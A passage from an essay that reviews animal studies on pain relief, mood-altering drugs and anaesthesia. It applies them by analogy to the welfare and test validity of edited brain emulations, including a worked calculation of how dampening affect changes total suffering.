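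By contrast, in a rat cancer experiment by Franchi and colleagues that Carbone and Austin cite, buprenorphine reduced the effects of surgery on stress hormones, natural killer cells and tumour spread more than morphine or fentanyl did. Because the same drug may ruin one experiment and improve another, a general statement that opioids affect immunity is a poor reason to withhold a particular opioid from a particular animal.

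Septic patients often receive opioids too. Chen and colleagues cite hospital records showing that 10.4 percent of those given opioids died within 28 days, compared with 2.4 percent of the others. Sicker patients are more likely to get opioids, which could account for some or all of the gap. But if opioids do worsen sepsis in people, the treated mice were a fair model of many patients, and the drug effect that seemed to spoil the experiment was evidence of a risk to those patients.

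### Experiments in which relief left the result alone

Sreelatha and colleagues compared five painkiller treatments with salt water in 42 female rats, seven to a group. The treatments were carprofen, meloxicam, each of these with buprenorphine, and buprenorphine with tramadol, a weaker opioid. They opened the spine in the middle of each rat's back, struck the spinal cord with a spring-loaded device, and gave the painkillers or salt water for five days. They then followed the rats for eight weeks.

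The untreated rats were clearly worse off. Their faces showed more pain on the first and seventh days, they weighed less for several weeks, and they moved less at night for the first two weeks. Activity is an imperfect measure of welfare because buprenorphine can itself make rats more active, but rats given carprofen or meloxicam alone were also more active than untreated rats.

The injury developed the same way in every group. On a 0-to-21 scale of hind-limb movement, all the rats scored 0 on the day after surgery and averaged about 18 after eight weeks, with no significant difference between groups at any stage. Spinal cord damage was also the same, with small cavities taking up 43 to 43.5 percent of the tissue examined in all six groups, compared with about 8 percent in an uninjured rat.

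With only seven rats per group, a real difference may fail to reach significance. According to the sample-size formula in the calculation about the memory edit, 15.7 / *d*², groups of this size have a good chance of revealing a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. Movement scores varied so little between rats that this is slightly more than one point out of 21, so relief can't have had much effect on walking. The team's memory test is weaker evidence. It measured whether rats preferred a new object to a familiar one, and injured rats in every group had largely lost that preference, which left little for a painkiller to impair.

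Other experiments show that giving a painkiller does not always relieve distress. In *Analgesic treatment limits surrogate parameters for early stress and pain response*, Staib-Lasarzik, Nagel and colleagues (2019) caused bleeding around the brain in some mice and a blow to the brain in others, then scored their distress a day later from 0 to 29. After the bleeding, untreated mice averaged 13.0, mice given buprenorphine averaged 7.0, and mice given meloxicam averaged 13.4. After the blow, untreated mice averaged 5.9, and none of the three drugs tested made a significant difference. If a laboratory compared mice given this dose of meloxicam with untreated mice and found the same results in both groups, the comparison would not show whether pain affected those results, because the treated mice would have been as distressed as the others.

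Food intake was a poor indicator of distress in that experiment. Mice almost stopped eating after the bleeding, and buprenorphine did not restore their appetite even though it nearly halved their distress. The researchers suggest nausea from the opioid as one reason. In mice that had surgery but no brain injury, exposing an artery in the neck caused about as much distress (6.4) as the whole procedure for the blow to the head. Much of the suffering in the bleeding experiment was therefore what Russell and Burch call contingent, because it came from the surgery used to cause the injury rather than the injury itself.

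Pain relief has had mixed effects in arthritis experiments. Hawkins and colleagues cite work in mice in which gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, reduced sensitivity to touch without interfering with the immune response. They also cite an experiment in which oral buprenorphine inhibited inflammation and joint damage in rats, an effect that would ruin most arthritis studies. Sreelatha and colleagues describe two more rat experiments. Buprenorphine left the disease unchanged in the first but altered it in the second. The first used male rats and the second used females from a related line, and the researchers induced arthritis by different methods, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

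Hawkins and colleagues propose using painkillers unless there is a sound scientific reason not to, and running small pilot studies to identify problems. They also caution against judging pain by visible signs of disease, since mice and rats with arthritis keep dosing themselves with painkillers after the swelling has gone down.

### Why there is so little evidence

Carbone and Austin wrote in 2016 that few studies had directly compared animals given pain relief with untreated animals, and that nobody had yet pooled the results in a meta-analysis. Other papers could provide some of the missing evidence if they recorded which animals got pain relief. To see whether they did, Carbone and Austin examined 400 papers involving major surgery from which the animals woke up, such as organ transplants and operations on the brain, chest or spine. When a paper cited an earlier one for its methods, they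 traced the references back.

Of the 400 papers, 338 mentioned anaesthesia or pain relief of some kind, but only 98 mentioned pain relief after the operation. None of the other 302 reported that the researchers had withheld painkillers, explained why, or discussed how pain might have affected the results. Some researchers may have given painkillers and thought them too routine to mention, but readers of these papers, including anyone trying to repeat the experiment, can't tell whether the animals were treated.

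Reporting was no better in prominent journals, and it was no better in papers on mice and rats from 2014–15 than in those written before new reporting guidelines appeared in 2010 and 2011. American Heart Association journals told authors to justify leaving out painkillers, but of the ten papers from these journals that Carbone and Austin scored, only two mentioned pain relief after surgery. Seven of the others described the anaesthetic but neither mentioned pain relief afterwards nor explained its absence. Reporting has improved somewhat since. Sreelatha and colleagues cite a review of skull surgery in rats and mice in which the share of cases with no report of anaesthesia and pain relief fell from 87.8 percent in 2009 to 74.8 percent in 2019.

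Carbone and Austin think the omission of painkillers from papers perpetuates itself. A scientist who reads dozens of papers without finding a painkiller may conclude that painkillers are incompatible with the method, leave them out, and publish another paper that doesn't mention them. Fenwick, Duffus and Griffin's *Pain Management for Animals Used in Science* (2014) supports this. It reports interviews held in Canada in 2012 with nine scientists, nine laboratory veterinarians and three people who were both. Some of the scientists said they had just kept the pain protocol already in use when they joined a laboratory.

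More than half of the scientists feared that painkillers would interfere with their experiments, but none of the veterinarians raised this concern. A pain researcher who worked hard to control every variable asked, "now you want me to add a variable?" A neuroscientist worried less about morphine than about who ran the experiment, since "it's always a different undergraduate and the data never match." A stroke researcher's laboratory had tried a local anaesthetic, a single injection of buprenorphine, and three injections of buprenorphine. It had seen some effect on stroke severity and more deaths among animals that received buprenorphine.

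About half of the participants, including some scientists, said that untreated pain also affects results. One pointed out that an animal with a sore paw may refuse a task that needs the paw, which would make its brain injury look worse than it is. A veterinarian complained that ethics committees ask researchers whether a drug could affect their results but rarely ask whether pain could. Twenty-one volunteers can't represent Canadian science, and Fenwick and colleagues don't claim they do. Still, the veterinarian identified a real bias in how people weigh the evidence. They treat the drug as an addition to the experiment and the pain as background, although the experimenter introduced both.

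### What carries over to emulations

No one has run any of these comparisons on emulations, so applying the results to them relies on analogy. The analogy is strongest for distress that the edit did not cause. An emulation in an uncomfortable virtual body could sleep badly, lose concentration and give up on tasks, as an animal in pain does, and some copies would cope better than others, which would add noise to the scores. The number of subjects a test needs grows with the square of the scores' standard deviation, so if discomfort raised the standard deviation by 25 percent, the team would need about 56 percent more emulations.

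Untreated distress can also hide an edit's harm, much as relief can. Suppose the virtual body is so unpleasant that even unedited copies rate their days at two on a scale from one to ten. An edit that would normally lower the rating by three points could then lower it by only one.

Testing may itself cause distress. In *Analgesics promote welfare and sustain tumour growth* (2017), mice became more sensitive to pressure as their breast tumours grew. By then they had also been through repeated anaesthesia, daily weighing, handling and separation from their cage-mates, and the researchers thought this combination might have been enough to make them more sensitive. Similarly, if a variant became irritable after weeks of questionnaires, either the edit or the questionnaires could be the cause. Comparing it with an unedited copy that had answered the same questionnaires would help to show which.

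The side effects of drugs may carry over much less to emulations. Buprenorphine can worsen sepsis because an injected drug acts on receptors throughout the body. An emulation may have no gut wall to leak and no immune system to suppress, and its operators could alter only one type of receptor in one region of the brain. If they copied a real drug's action throughout the simulated brain, they would also reproduce its effects on alertness and mood. Even a very local change could have side effects if the same circuit also served attention or learning. Software relief could therefore be more selective than a drug, but its makers would have to show that it was, starting with unedited copies that are not in distress.

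The effects of pain may not carry over completely to an emulation, because many of them depend in animals on hormones from outside the brain. If engineers leave out the adrenal glands, or represent them by a crude formula, distress might harm an emulation's memory and sleep less than it would a person's. That would be convenient for a team interested only in emulations, but it would mislead a team that hoped to learn what the same edit would do to a living brain.

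The greatest difference is the experiments' purpose. Pain was incidental in nearly all of these studies. Sreelatha and colleagues wanted to know whether painkillers would disturb a model of paralysis, and they could relieve the rats' pain without spoiling the results because walking did not depend on how the rats felt. Had they wanted to measure how much a spinal injury hurts, the same drugs would have ruined the result, because the treated rats' faces looked no different in the week after surgery than before it. A team that has to find out whether an edit makes people miserable has the same problem. More selective relief won't solve it, because even a painkiller with no side effects would remove what the team is trying to measure.

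## Dampening affect during a test

An emulation's operators could dampen its affect by blocking pain signals before they reach the brain model, turning down the circuits that produce emotion, or raising the emulation's baseline mood. Each method would change a test's results in a different way.

The edited copy might rate its days at three while the unedited copy rates them at six. Blocking pain signals from the simulated body might stop an ache, but the edited copy's rating would probably stay at three, because its low mood starts with a receptor in the frontal cortex. If the operators halve emotion in both copies, the gap between the ratings shrinks from three points to one and a half. If they instead raise both copies' mood by three points, the ratings become six and nine, and the gap is still three.

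Raising both baselines therefore looks best for measuring the fall in mood. But a copy that already rates its days at eight can't go up by three on a ten-point scale, and nobody knows whether a brain has a setting that adds the same amount to every mood. Raising the mood also hides the effects the low mood would have had, such as the variant's refusal of the promising project.

Bradley and Saad discuss a more targeted method, in which the makers monitor an emulation's brain states and prevent any that correspond to suffering in humans. They doubt it would work for Emma, because she spends much of her training in states far outside the normal human range, where neuroscience would be a poor guide to what she feels. A variant with one altered receptor should stay closer to that range. But badly failed variants are the most likely to fall outside it, and they are also the most in need of relief.

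### Virtual painkillers and the disabled pain centre

Sandberg proposes blocking pain signals. He says in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* that virtual painkillers might be "way better than real painkillers" because "you literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain." He also suggested to Live Science that engineers might leave pain systems out of the simulation altogether.

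Leaving out pain signals seems feasible once there is an emulation to try it on. Pain from a simulated body reaches the brain model through inputs that engineers write, so they could omit those inputs without understanding what the brain does with them. In a test of a memory edit, this would remove the suffering that comes from a badly made virtual body, with little effect on the data. But as Ars Technica points out, the proposal assumes that pain is the only source of suffering. Boredom, grief and low mood arise within the brain, so omitting pain inputs would not prevent them.

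To reach those, the makers would have to change the brain model itself, and Bradley and Saad object to that. They grant that developing Emma from the outset with a disabled pain centre might make her less susceptible to suffering, but argue that it would probably impair her ability to function, which would be bad for her and for anyone hoping to benefit from her work. They compare the difficulty to keeping a person out of one psychological state while leaving the rest of their psychology intact, or to changing a language model's behaviour in one narrow domain.

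The objection is strongest for a mind that has to grow up without pain. A variant copied from an adult already has that adult's habits and memories, including what pain taught the adult to avoid, and a few weeks of dampening need not erase them. Some people with brain injuries feel pain without minding it, which also suggests that a mind can lose part of its suffering and keep working. But an impairment that does the variant no lasting harm could still ruin a test. If a person normally drops a failing plan partly because it has begun to feel bad, a dampened variant may persist with it, and the team would then be measuring the judgment of a mind that lacks one of its usual sources of information.

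### Emotion, serotonin and moral judgment

The closest evidence on how much dampening would alter an emulation's judgment comes mostly from experiments in which researchers put people in a particular mood or gave them a drug.

*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reviews experiments built on a pair of dilemmas. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one version, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. People are much less likely to approve of pushing the man, and one influential explanation is that the thought of pushing him provokes a stronger emotional reaction. Inducing disgust makes people less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, and inducing anger makes them more willing.

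In an experiment by Pastötter and colleagues, which Siegel and Crockett describe, people in a negative mood were more likely to say no when asked whether harming one person was permissible. They were also more likely to say no when asked whether *not* harming that person was permissible, an answer that favoured the harm. A low mood seems to have made them readier to reject whatever they were asked about. A team that used only one wording could therefore mistake a variant's low mood for a change in its values.

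Turning down emotional circuits roughly resembles damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in emotion and valuation. Patients with this damage are more likely than other people to endorse sacrificing one person to save many. The comparison is crude, since an injury destroys all of the tissue's functions, but it gives a reason to expect that a heavily dampened variant would give unusual answers to moral questions.

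The drug experiments are better controlled. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues tested citalopram, a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI). SSRIs are antidepressants that prolong the action of the chemical messenger serotonin. The team compared citalopram with a placebo and with atomoxetine, which acts on a different messenger, noradrenaline. According to NEJM Clinician, they used a double-blind crossover design with 24 healthy volunteers, so each person served as their own control. On citalopram, people were more likely to judge harmful actions forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as in pushing the man. They also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Citalopram made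 people less likely to reject unfair offers, which would have cost the other player money.

A larger experiment replaced hypothetical deaths with real electric shocks. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 healthy volunteers either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo. They set the shock for each person at a level that was mildly painful. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between different amounts of money and numbers of shocks, where the money was always for the volunteer and the shocks were sometimes for the volunteer and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out. Leaving aside an adjustment for people's greater sensitivity to losses, the team modelled the value of switching from one option to another as

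value = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks,

where κ measures aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ near 1 would pay a great deal to prevent a single one.

Citalopram raised the price people put on a shock to themselves from 35 to 60 pence, and on a shock to the stranger from 44 to 73 pence. The effect was larger in people who received a higher dose for their body weight. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which a test with about 60 subjects per group would have a good chance of detecting. The drug did not change pain thresholds, so it had not made the shocks more painful. The effect held whether pressing a button increased or reduced the pain, which shows that people had not merely become slower to act.

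The volunteers on citalopram were not calmer, so these results do not show that calmer people make different moral choices, though they are often read that way. The volunteers reported feeling slightly more "troubled" and "feeble", but these differences were not significant after correction for the number of feelings tested, and controlling for those feelings did not remove the effect. Siegel and Crockett likewise report that changes in mood did not explain the results in the ultimatum game. In these experiments, a drug that doctors prescribe for mood changed what people valued by some route other than mood. A team that used a faithful copy of citalopram to relieve its variants might therefore alter their values even if their mood ratings stayed the same.

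The same paper reports a companion experiment with 86 volunteers in which levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, reduced people's usual tendency to spare a stranger more than themselves. People on levodopa gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the session than people on a placebo did, but the two groups' reported feelings did not differ significantly. An edit that acts on dopamine, as a memory edit might, could therefore make a variant more selfish without any sign in its mood.

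### Learning from reward

A test of an edit would probably last weeks, so longer courses of a drug are a closer guide than single doses. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) gave 32 healthy people escitalopram, the active half of citalopram, and 34 others a placebo for an average of 26 days. They then ran a long series of tests of memory, attention, decision-making and social judgment.

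The drug reduced reinforcement sensitivity, which is how strongly a person's choices follow past rewards and punishments. This differs from how fast a person learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people have learned equally well that one picture brings more reward than another, by 0.4 on some scale. In a standard model, the chance of choosing the better picture is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4*s*)), where *s* is reinforcement sensitivity. A person with *s* at 5 picks it 88 percent of the time. A person with *s* at 2.5 has learned just as much but picks it only 73 percent of the time, because the difference in reward affects their choices less.

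Langley and colleagues found lower sensitivity in two tasks. In one, where the better choice switches partway through, the difference did not show in ordinary measures such as the number of errors, but only in a model fitted to each choice. In the other, people on escitalopram were less likely to repeat a choice that had just paid off. The researchers suggest that this could explain the emotional blunting that many patients on SSRIs describe. However, the only questionnaire that differed significantly between the groups was one on sexual function. Mood ratings alone would not have revealed the effect, so a team that dampens affect in its variants should also record the choices those variants make.

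The finding is not secure. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (Langley, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports a third task from the same trial, which 64 volunteers did in a brain scanner. Sensitivity did not differ between the groups, but people on escitalopram learned more slowly from punishment, a difference that was credible only at the 90 percent level. Results also differed in direction across earlier trials that the paper reviews. A week on an SSRI increased learning from punishment and reduced learning from reward in one trial, while two weeks improved learning from both in another.

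The 2023 paper also found no effect on moral judgment, unlike the single-dose experiments. The brain may adapt to the drug over three weeks, the newer test may be less sensitive, or the result from 24 people may have been partly due to chance. If adaptation is the reason, a team might do better to start dampening its emulations well before the test, so that any short-lived effects have time to fade.

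### Acetaminophen and blunted feeling

Acetaminophen (paracetamol, sold in the United States as Tylenol) may come closer to dampening than the antidepressants do, because it seems to weaken both pleasant and unpleasant reactions. PsyPost's *Pain reliever acetaminophen may be diminishing your joy, study finds* (2015) describes the first experiment in *Over-the-Counter Relief From Pains and Pleasures Alike*, in which 82 students took either 1,000 mg or a placebo and rated 40 photographs. Those on acetaminophen rated the unpleasant pictures less negatively and the pleasant ones less positively, and reported weaker emotional reactions to both. Participants in a second experiment showed the same pattern, but the drug did not change their ratings of how saturated the colours were, so it had not simply pushed people towards the middle of every scale.

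Acetaminophen may also blunt reactions to other people's feelings. Fortune (2016) reports on two experiments at Ohio State University, with 80 and 114 students. In one, students heard loud bursts of white noise (described in more detail in *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy*). Those who had taken the drug found the noise less unpleasant, thought it would bother another student less, and felt less concern for someone else who had to hear it. In a later experiment, *A Social Analgesic?*, people read about pleasant things happening to others. The drug reduced the pleasure and empathy they felt by about two thirds of a standard deviation. It did not significantly change how much pleasure they thought the other people felt, but the measured difference was about 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small reliably would take about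 170 people per group, and this experiment had fewer than 60 per group, so the drug may have affected people's perception of others' feelings too.

Later experiments have not consistently reproduced acetaminophen's emotional effects. But *Social pain*, a systematic review of treatments for the hurt of rejection and exclusion, reports that all the acetaminophen trials it covered found a benefit. In one trial, people took 1,000 mg a day, and their hurt feelings did not fall significantly until the ninth day. If the drug takes that long to work on everyday feelings, a single dose about an hour before a test may do less than the early experiments implied.

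Calculating masking requires knowing how much judgment changes for each unit of change in mood, and none of these experiments provides that number. Mood hardly changed in the serotonin experiments, and most of the outcomes in the acetaminophen experiments were themselves reports of feeling. The trolley experiments show that mood can affect judgment, but the direction depends on the emotion and the question.

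Dampening seems least likely to affect outcomes that involve little feeling. Three weeks of escitalopram had no significant effect on memory, attention, mental flexibility or the ability to hold back a response. This is consistent with the idea that a team could relieve its variants and still measure how many digits they can hold in memory. But with about 33 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect a difference only if it was at least 0.7 standard deviations. The volunteers also had above-average IQs and no psychiatric illness, which Langley and colleagues warn may make effects harder to see.

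### Milder suffering in more subjects

When mood is the outcome being measured, dampening shrinks the effect the team is looking for, so the team may run more emulations. Whether dampening still reduces total suffering depends on where the noise in the data comes from. The following derivation is illustrative and uses simple assumptions and invented numbers.

Let *d* be the fraction of affect left after dampening, so that *d* = 1 means none and *d* = 0.5 means half strength. An edit that would lower mood by δ points now lowers it by *d*δ. The noise has two parts. One part, with standard deviation *m*, does not depend on affect and includes careless answers and rounding to the nearest point. The other, with standard deviation *v* at full strength, consists of ordinary good and bad days, and dampening shrinks it to *dv*. If the two are independent, the variance of a rating is *m*² + *d*²*v*².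 The number of runs needed grows with the variance and falls with the square of the effect, so for a given edit

runs needed ∝ (*m*² + *d*²*v*²) / *d*².

If each run contains suffering in proportion to *d*, and suffering adds up across runs, then

total suffering ∝ *d* × (*m*² + *d*²*v*²) / *d*² = *m*²/*d* + *dv*².

If all the noise is fixed, *v* is zero and total suffering is proportional to 1/*d*. Halving the intensity then quadruples the number of runs needed and so doubles the total suffering, which means that, by this measure, it is best not to dampen at all.

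The answer changes if some of the noise comes from mood, because dampening reduces that noise along with the effect. The total is then smallest where its slope, −*m*²/*d*² + *v*², is zero, at *d* = *m*/*v*. This reduces affect only if *m* is less than *v*. If mood varies from day to day twice as much as the rating errors do, the team should dampen affect to half its undampened level. The table shows both cases as multiples of the undampened test.

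| Affect remaining | Runs, fixed noise only | Total suffering, fixed noise only | Runs, *v* = 2*m* | Total suffering, *v* = 2*m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 20.8 | 2.1 |

Suppose an edit lowers mood by half a point, fixed noise (*m*) is one point, and the variation that shrinks with dampening (*v*) is two points. An undampened test then needs about 310 emulations per group, and a test at half strength needs about 500. Half strength is the best case, and it reduces total suffering by only a fifth. Dampening to below a quarter strength causes more total suffering than not dampening at all. Comparing branches that start from the same stored state would remove much of the day-to-day variation they share, so the test would need fewer runs. But the remaining noise would be mostly fixed, and dampening would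 then increase total suffering because of the extra runs it requires.

The calculation so far treats a pain of eight as twice as bad as a pain of four, but many people would say it is much worse than that. If badness grows as intensity to the power *k*, then with fixed noise the total is proportional to *d*^(*k*−2). Halving the intensity doubles the total when *k* is 1, leaves it unchanged when *k* is 2 and halves it when *k* is 3, so dampening lowers the total only when *k* exceeds 2. When mood adds noise of its own, a little dampening lowers the total whenever *k* exceeds 2*m*²/(*m*² + *v*²), which is less than 2. Someone who believes that no number of mild discomforts could be as bad as one agony should dampen whether or not mood adds noise. No experiment can settle the value of *k*, because it is partly an ethical question.

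Counting only suffering leaves out some drawbacks of dampening. Dampening also reduces pleasure, so variants whose lives are mostly pleasant may be worse off. Larger tests also create and delete more emulations. Bradley and Saad argue that creating such minds for a maker's purposes can wrong them, and so can destroying them, regardless of any pain they feel. On their view, a test with four mildly unhappy variants could be worse than a test with one very unhappy variant, even if the total suffering were equal.

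### Effects that need strong feeling

If dampening makes an effect smaller, more runs can make up for it. But some effects appear only once affect is strong enough. Dampening removes these entirely, so more runs won't reveal them.

Suppose an emulation's judgment holds up until its distress passes seven on a ten-point scale and then collapses. Unedited copies average five and edited ones average eight, both with a standard deviation of one. At full strength, about 84 percent of the edited copies pass seven, compared with about 2 percent of the unedited ones, and a small test would detect the difference. If the team halves everyone's distress, the edited copies average four with a standard deviation of a half. The threshold is then six standard deviations above their average, and only about one in a billion will reach it. The formula for the number of runs is valid only if half the affect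 gives half the effect. Here it gives practically none, so adding runs would only produce a more precise estimate of an effect near zero.

The other ways of dampening fail here too. Raising everyone's mood by three points would preserve the gap in mood but keep the edited copies below the threshold. A monitor that blocked the worst states would remove the moments when judgment fails.

No one has shown that human judgment has a threshold of this sort, but the citalopram results hint at something similar. The drug changed people's verdicts on emotionally vivid harms but not on impersonal ones. Siegel and Crockett recount that when the researchers split the volunteers by empathy score, almost the whole effect came from the high scorers. There were only 24 volunteers, so each half was small. But if the pattern is real, testing only people with muted reactions would have made the drug appear to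 have no effect on moral judgment.

A team might try to find a threshold by starting with heavy dampening and gradually reducing it. In the invented example, no edited copies would fail at a quarter of normal affect, practically none at half, about 9 percent at three quarters, and 84 percent at full affect. A team that stopped at half would have seen no failures and would have no reason to expect any in the people who adopt the edit.

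## Anaesthesia and running only part of the mind

Surgeons anaesthetize an animal because they have to cut into it while it is alive. An emulation's operators can stop the program, edit the stored copy and start it again, and a stopped emulation presumably feels nothing. Anaesthesia is therefore useful only for tests that need the edited brain to be active, where operators hope it will prevent any experience. Scientists dispute whether anaesthesia always removes experience and still do not understand how the drugs cause unconsciousness, as Nagayama, Hasegawa-Ishii and Kikuta (2024) point out in *Anesthetized animal experiments for neuroscience research*.

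An anaesthetized animal perceives no pain, is unaware of its surroundings, forms no memories and can't move. An emulation's operators might produce some of these effects without the others, for example by disconnecting the simulated muscles and blocking new memories. The emulation could then suffer without being able to show it or remember it afterwards. Only unawareness protects the emulation, and it is the hardest of the four effects to check.

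The team could use an anaesthetized run to check whether an edited brain is stable, meaning that its activity neither dies away nor grows without limit. They could also detect some seizures, and measure how excitable the neurons are and how the edited circuit responds to a click or a flash. For the memory edit, they could check whether neurons in the frontal cortex now react more strongly to the chemical messenger, but not whether the variant can hold ten digits in memory. They also could not observe a mood that settles over weeks, or assess values and judgment, which requires seeing the choices someone makes while awake.

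Some changes in simple circuits need waking experience too. When awake mice smell the same odour repeatedly, cells in the olfactory bulb gradually respond less to it, and their responses take months to recover. Nagayama and colleagues report that anaesthesia prevents this change. An edit to a learning rate might therefore seem to do nothing in an anaesthetized brain.

### Awake and anaesthetized brains compared

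Haider, Häusser and Carandini (2013) measured the excitation and inhibition reaching neurons in the visual cortex of mice during visual stimulation. Under anaesthesia, inhibition rose and fell with excitation, and the neurons responded for a long time to stimuli across a wide area. In awake mice, inhibition was much stronger than excitation, and stimuli over a very broad area triggered it. Nagayama and colleagues credit this strong inhibition with making waking responses briefer and more selective.

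Individual neurons also differ electrically between the two states. *Active cortical networks promote shunting fast synaptic inhibition in vivo* reports an average membrane resistance of 87.2 megaohms in 14 neurons from anaesthetized mice and 50.6 megaohms in 13 neurons from awake mice. Voltage is current times resistance, so the same steady current would shift an awake neuron's voltage 58 percent as far as an anaesthetized neuron's. But the awake neurons also rested closer to their firing voltage, so resistance alone doesn't show in which state a neuron fires more easily.

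An edit that strengthens inhibition might do little under anaesthesia but much more when the emulation is awake. In *Visual Processing by Calretinin Expressing Inhibitory Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, researchers used light to switch on one type of inhibitory neuron. The resulting drop in visual responses was clearly significant in awake mice (6.8 percent) but not in anaesthetized mice (2.8 percent). The difference between the two groups was not quite significant (p = 0.057), so the experiment only suggests that anaesthesia weakened the effect.

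Anaesthesia also alters the first stage of hearing, where scientists had expected a smaller effect. Gosselin, Bagur and Bathellier (2024), in *Massive perturbation of sound representations by anesthesia in the auditory brainstem*, played 307 short sounds to four mice, first awake and then under isoflurane, an inhaled anaesthetic. They recorded the same 163 neurons in both states. Of the 129 that responded clearly to their preferred tone in at least one state, 35 switched between excitation and inhibition, and only 36 showed no significant change.

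The team then trained a program to identify the sound from the neurons' activity. When trained and tested on the same state, it was right 49 percent of the time for awake mice and 60 percent for anaesthetized ones. When trained on one state and tested on the other, it was right at most 10 percent of the time, though guessing would have been right 0.3 percent of the time. The anaesthetized brain carried about as much information about sounds but encoded it differently.

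Earlier researchers had missed this because they compared averages from different sets of neurons, and the averages hardly differ. An emulation's operators could avoid that mistake by following every neuron. They could still miss distress in an anaesthetized copy if they looked for the patterns that go with it in waking copies. If emotional circuits change as much as the hearing circuit did, those patterns could be absent whether or not the copy was suffering.

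### When an edit and an anaesthetic interact

Mutant mice are the nearest available substitute for edited emulations. In *Homozygous CHD8 mutation intensifies ASD phenotypes and attenuates sex differences*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied mice with a mutation in a gene linked to autism. They recorded neurons in some mice under the anaesthetic urethane and in others awake. In both states, neurons in the thalamus and one part of the hippocampus fired faster in male mutants than in normal males. But in the cortex, the mutation raised firing under urethane and lowered it in awake mice.

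The reversal needs to be replicated, because the awake groups had only three or four mice each and the cortical increase was not among the main effects the team reported under urethane. If the reversal is real, a team that used only anaesthetized mice would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

Other abnormalities persist under anaesthesia. Mice that lack the gene *Fmr1*, a model of fragile X syndrome, respond too strongly to sounds when awake. *Cortical layer-specific abnormalities in auditory responses in a mouse model of Fragile X Syndrome* cites recordings that show the same overly strong responses under the anaesthetic urethane, and suggests that the way urethane acts may explain why the results match. Isoflurane, another anaesthetic, instead weakens hearing.

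The choice of anaesthetic matters even when the animals seem equally unconscious. Sugino, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Subtype-specific modulation of inhibitory interneurons by general anesthetics*, gave mice isoflurane, propofol and ketamine on separate days, at doses that suppressed reflexes about equally. Ketamine increased activity in 17.6 percent of the excitatory neurons they recorded, against about 4 percent for each of the other drugs. Equal loss of reflexes would therefore be weak evidence that the animals were equally unaware.

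An edit may also change a copy's sensitivity to anaesthetics. *Enhanced Sensitivity and Altered EEG Patterns During General Anesthesia in BTBR Mice* describes a strain of mice with autism-like traits. Sevoflurane had to fall to a lower concentration before these mice could right themselves than it did for ordinary mice. If an edit had this effect, the same dose would put edited copies under more deeply than unedited ones, and the team might mistake the extra depth for damage. An edit that made a copy resistant would be more dangerous, because the copy might be awake during a test designed for an unconscious subject.

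Seizures are among the failures a team would most want to catch, but a test under anaesthesia can miss them. *Sleep in Kcna2 knockout mice* describes mice that lack a potassium channel. They looked healthy for two weeks, then died of a generalized seizure at an average age of 17 days. They needed the same dose of anaesthetic as their littermates and woke from it as quickly. Of the seizures recorded over their last few days, 47 percent occurred in waking and 30 percent in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. A team could partly make up for the missed seizures by stimulating the edited circuit with increasing strength until a seizure starts, then comparing that threshold with an unedited copy's.

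### Anaesthetics that protect neurons

Stroke researchers have a related difficulty, because some anaesthetics reduce the damage the researchers are trying to measure. In *Induction of ischemic stroke in awake freely moving mice*, Seto, Taylor and colleagues (2014) used a laser and a light-sensitive dye to block a brain artery in mice that were awake or under isoflurane. They injected salt water or a drug that blocks one type of nicotinic receptor ninety minutes after starting the laser. Each group below had nine or ten mice, and the figures are the average volume of dead tissue a day later, in cubic millimetres.

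| | Awake | 20 minutes of isoflurane |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | 17.2 | 11.7 |
| Drug | 13.3 | 11.7 |

The drug reduced the damage by 23 percent in awake mice but had no effect under isoflurane, so a team that anaesthetized every mouse would have discarded it. Isoflurane can block the same receptor as the drug, so it may already have provided the same protection. However, the drug's benefit was only 3.9 cubic millimetres larger in awake mice, with a standard error of about 2, so chance could still explain the difference.

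*Evidence for the Use of Isoflurane as a Replacement for Chloral Hydrate Anesthesia in Experimental Stroke* reports that MK801, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, reduced stroke damage under both isoflurane and chloral hydrate. The duration of anaesthesia can also affect the amount of damage. In *Isoflurane Anesthesia Initiated at the Onset of Reperfusion*, 15 minutes of isoflurane, started as blood flow returned, significantly reduced brain damage, but 30 minutes did not.

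Of the anaesthetics that protect neurons, ketamine has the worst reputation. Carbone and Austin describe CAMARADES, a ten-item checklist for animal studies in neuroscience, which recommends avoiding such anaesthetics and names only ketamine as an example. They call the list incomplete, and the isoflurane results support this. In *The IMPROVE Guidelines*, Percie du Sert, Alfieri and colleagues (2017) advise stroke researchers to use the same anaesthetic protocol for every animal and to assign treatments at random, so that the anaesthetic's protection isn't mistaken for the drug's. But they warn that a very large protective effect from the anaesthetic could still mask a smaller, real effect of the drug.

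An edit could kill neurons by overexciting them, as happens in a stroke. If the emulation models this process, an anaesthetic that reduces excitation would protect the variant during the test, and the damage would begin after it woke. If the emulation leaves out cell death, no test on it will find the problem, whether the variant is awake or not.

### Running only the edited circuit

Operators could run only the edited circuit instead of anaesthetising the whole brain. They would first record every signal that reaches the circuit in an unedited, waking copy, then replay those signals into the edited circuit. One contented copy could supply the input for thousands of tests. But the recorded signals can't change in response to what the edited circuit does.

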